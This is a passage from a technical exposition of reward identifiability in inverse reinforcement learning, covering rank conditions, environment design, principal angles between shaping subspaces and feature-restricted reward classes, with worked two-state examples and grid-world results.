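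The proof starts from an explicit pair of transition laws that has this property but may be far from the original law. It then moves a small distance from the original law towards each member of the pair. The determinant that certifies the rank condition is a polynomial in this distance and is not identically zero, so it has only finitely many zeros, and arbitrarily small steps avoid them. This also shows that pairs of transition laws satisfying the rank condition are dense among all pairs, which supports the result of the random trials. A single expert leaves a shaping subspace of dimension |S| undetermined, so with at least two states and no restriction on the reward, exact transfer to a neighbourhood is impossible.

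### Experts who only maximise return

The theorems for regularised experts rely on action probabilities, from which the observer can infer the size of each loss. When an expert only maximises return, the observer learns only that the losses are not negative, so the feasible rewards for each environment form a cone. An intersection of cones is also a cone, so the observer cannot determine the reward's scale by seeing more environments.

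If the expert strictly prefers its actions in every state of finitely many environments, the true reward lies in the interior of every cone, and a small enough change in any direction leaves it there. A finite number of strict choices can therefore narrow down the reward but cannot determine it exactly, even up to scale and a constant. Even when the rank condition removes the free directions from the intersection of the cones, a region of possible rewards remains.

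In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show how small the region can become if the observer designs the environments. They aim to recover rewards that depend only on the state, up to scale and an additive constant. If the observer can choose any transitions, the number of environments needed to find a reward on d states to within ε grows only as log(d/ε).

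The method has two stages. The first is a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state forever or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state it prefers. Each environment compares many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates, so finding the best state takes about log₂ d environments, and finding the worst takes about log₂ d more. Setting the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1 fixes the scale and the constant.

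In the second stage, the agent can stay in its state s or accept a gamble that takes it to the worst state with probability α or the best state with probability 1 − α, and then stay there permanently. If it accepts, R(s) is at most 1 − α, and if it declines, R(s) is at least 1 − α. The observer runs a binary search on α in all states at once. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the two stages together take about 20 environments.

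Few observers can choose environments so freely, so Amin and Singh also study a greedy rule for choosing from a limited set, in which the observer picks the environment guaranteed to remove the largest volume of remaining rewards. The greedy rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) environments to come within ε of what the best strategy guarantees with n, where V is the initial volume. In their maze example, an agent walks to a square x by the shortest path, which does not reveal whether another square y is also rewarding. Adding walls that make the route to x long and the route to y short can reveal this. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 follow-up, mainly aims to generalise to new tasks, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies how to choose environments when the observer has only a handful of rounds.

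### How different must the environments be?

The rank condition either holds or fails, which is of limited use when the observer has only recordings of the experts' behavior. In a 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example where the condition holds but the recovered reward is the negative of the true one. The example has two states, with a true reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Actions have no effect in one of the two observed environments and almost none in the other, so both experts are also almost optimal under the negated reward.

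In a third environment, one action keeps the agent in the first state, and every other action moves it permanently to the second state. (The printed formula has s = 1 where the reported result requires s = 0.) An agent trained on the negated reward gets a return 4.81 below the optimum of about 16.2. Both figures include the entropy bonus.

They propose measuring the difference between two transition laws by the principal angles between their shaping subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second angle is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

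In the two-state example, the vectors perpendicular to the constants are the multiples of (1, 3, −1, −3) when moves always work and of (1, 2, −1, −2) when they work half the time. The cosine of the angle between them is 14/√200, or 0.99, so the second principal angle is 8.1°. If the actions exchange their effects, the vector is (3, 1, −3, −1), and its angle with (1, 3, −1, −3) is 53.1°.

Suppose that both experts are optimal for the recovered reward to within ε̂. In each environment, the recovered reward must then be close to the true reward plus some shaping term. When the two shaping subspaces meet at a wide angle, few rewards meet both requirements, but when the angle is narrow, rewards far from the true one can do so. By Theorem 3.10, a policy trained on the recovered reward has a shortfall under the true reward of at most

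ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

in every environment with the same states and actions. Here θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the penalty and the class of rewards. With the same constants, the bound for the 53.1° pair is about 40 times smaller than for the 8.1° pair.

For entropy with weight 1 and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's explicit formula multiplies ε̂ by about 90 million for the 8.1° pair. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, both experts would have to be optimal to within about 10⁻⁹. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe such constants as worst-case and say future work may improve them.

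A second theorem covers a single expert and a new environment close to the original. Its bound contains the squared sine of the largest principal angle between the two environments, so a small angle is now better. With two states, the largest angle is the second one, and its squared sine is 0.02 if half the moves start to fail and 0.64 if the actions swap effects. So when observing behavior in a pair of environments reveals little about the reward, the reward transfers well between them.

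An experiment tested the two-expert result in a grid world where wind pushes the agent one cell further with some probability. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, with between 1,000 and a million recordings of each. Stronger wind increased the second principal angle, brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer to a south wind and to a windless grid with permuted actions. The improvement is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment did not measure how tight the bound is.

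Their proofs need a steep penalty so that a small shortfall implies a small error in the reward, up to shaping. They expect similar guarantees to be difficult for an expert who maximises only return, without further assumptions.

### Restricting the form of the reward

If only one environment is available, the observer can instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = Φw, where each column of Φ is one feature. Proposition 4.14 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper gives a condition under which a single expert with a steep penalty then determines the reward exactly:

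rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ, with Ξ = [E − γP, Ψ],

where the columns of Ψ are the costs that the expert must keep within limits. The condition means that no nonzero combination of features is also a combination of shaping rewards and costs. Without limits on costs, the features must simply avoid U.

In the two-state example, the only state rewards in U are constants, so state rewards almost meet the condition. Fixing the reward at y to zero rules out nonzero constants and leaves one feature, being at x. If the expert stays at x and moves at y, each with probability 4/5, the only solution to the entropy model's equations is R(x) = 2 log 4, or 2.77. We could equally assume that the expert is only avoiding two actions, with one feature for moving at x and one for staying at y. This class also meets the condition, and its only solution is (0, −1.39, −1.39, 0).

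Each class contains exactly one reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly. If the two actions swap effects, an agent with the first reward will usually move at x and stay at y, while an agent with the second will usually stay at x and move at y. The rank condition guarantees the correct reward only if the true reward belongs to the chosen class, and recordings from one environment may not show whether it does.

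In some applications there are good reasons to restrict the reward to a particular class. Rolland and colleagues study a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its decisions. With 400 states and two environments, the matrix has rank 552, far below the 799 needed to identify an arbitrary reward up to a constant. But accounting suggests three features for the reward: sales, remaining capital and investment. If the reward is a combination of these, the two experts' behavior identifies it exactly, including the constant, because no combination of the three features is constant.

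Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their condition in the 36-cell grid world with two limits on the agent's behaviour. After inferring the reward, they removed the limits and summed the absolute differences between the resulting occupancy measure and that of an expert free of the limits.

| Cells that may have a reward | Limits included in the inference | Limits ignored |
|---|---|---|
| the 20 boundary cells (condition holds) | 0.00000013 | 0.24 |
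| all 36 cells (condition fails) | 0.021 | 0.28 |

This was a favourable test because both classes contained the true reward and the transitions did not change. Ignoring the limits caused the largest errors, whichever class the observer used.

If the expert only maximises return, a feature class can remove the free directions but not the one-sided ones. With the single feature of being at x, the two-state expert is optimal whenever R(x) ≥ 0. In any given environment, all positive values lead to the same policy, so only the scale remains unknown. With the two features for avoided actions, the observer learns only that neither action has a positive reward. The ratio of the two penalties remains unknown, and it can determine what the agent does in an environment where it must take at least one of these actions.
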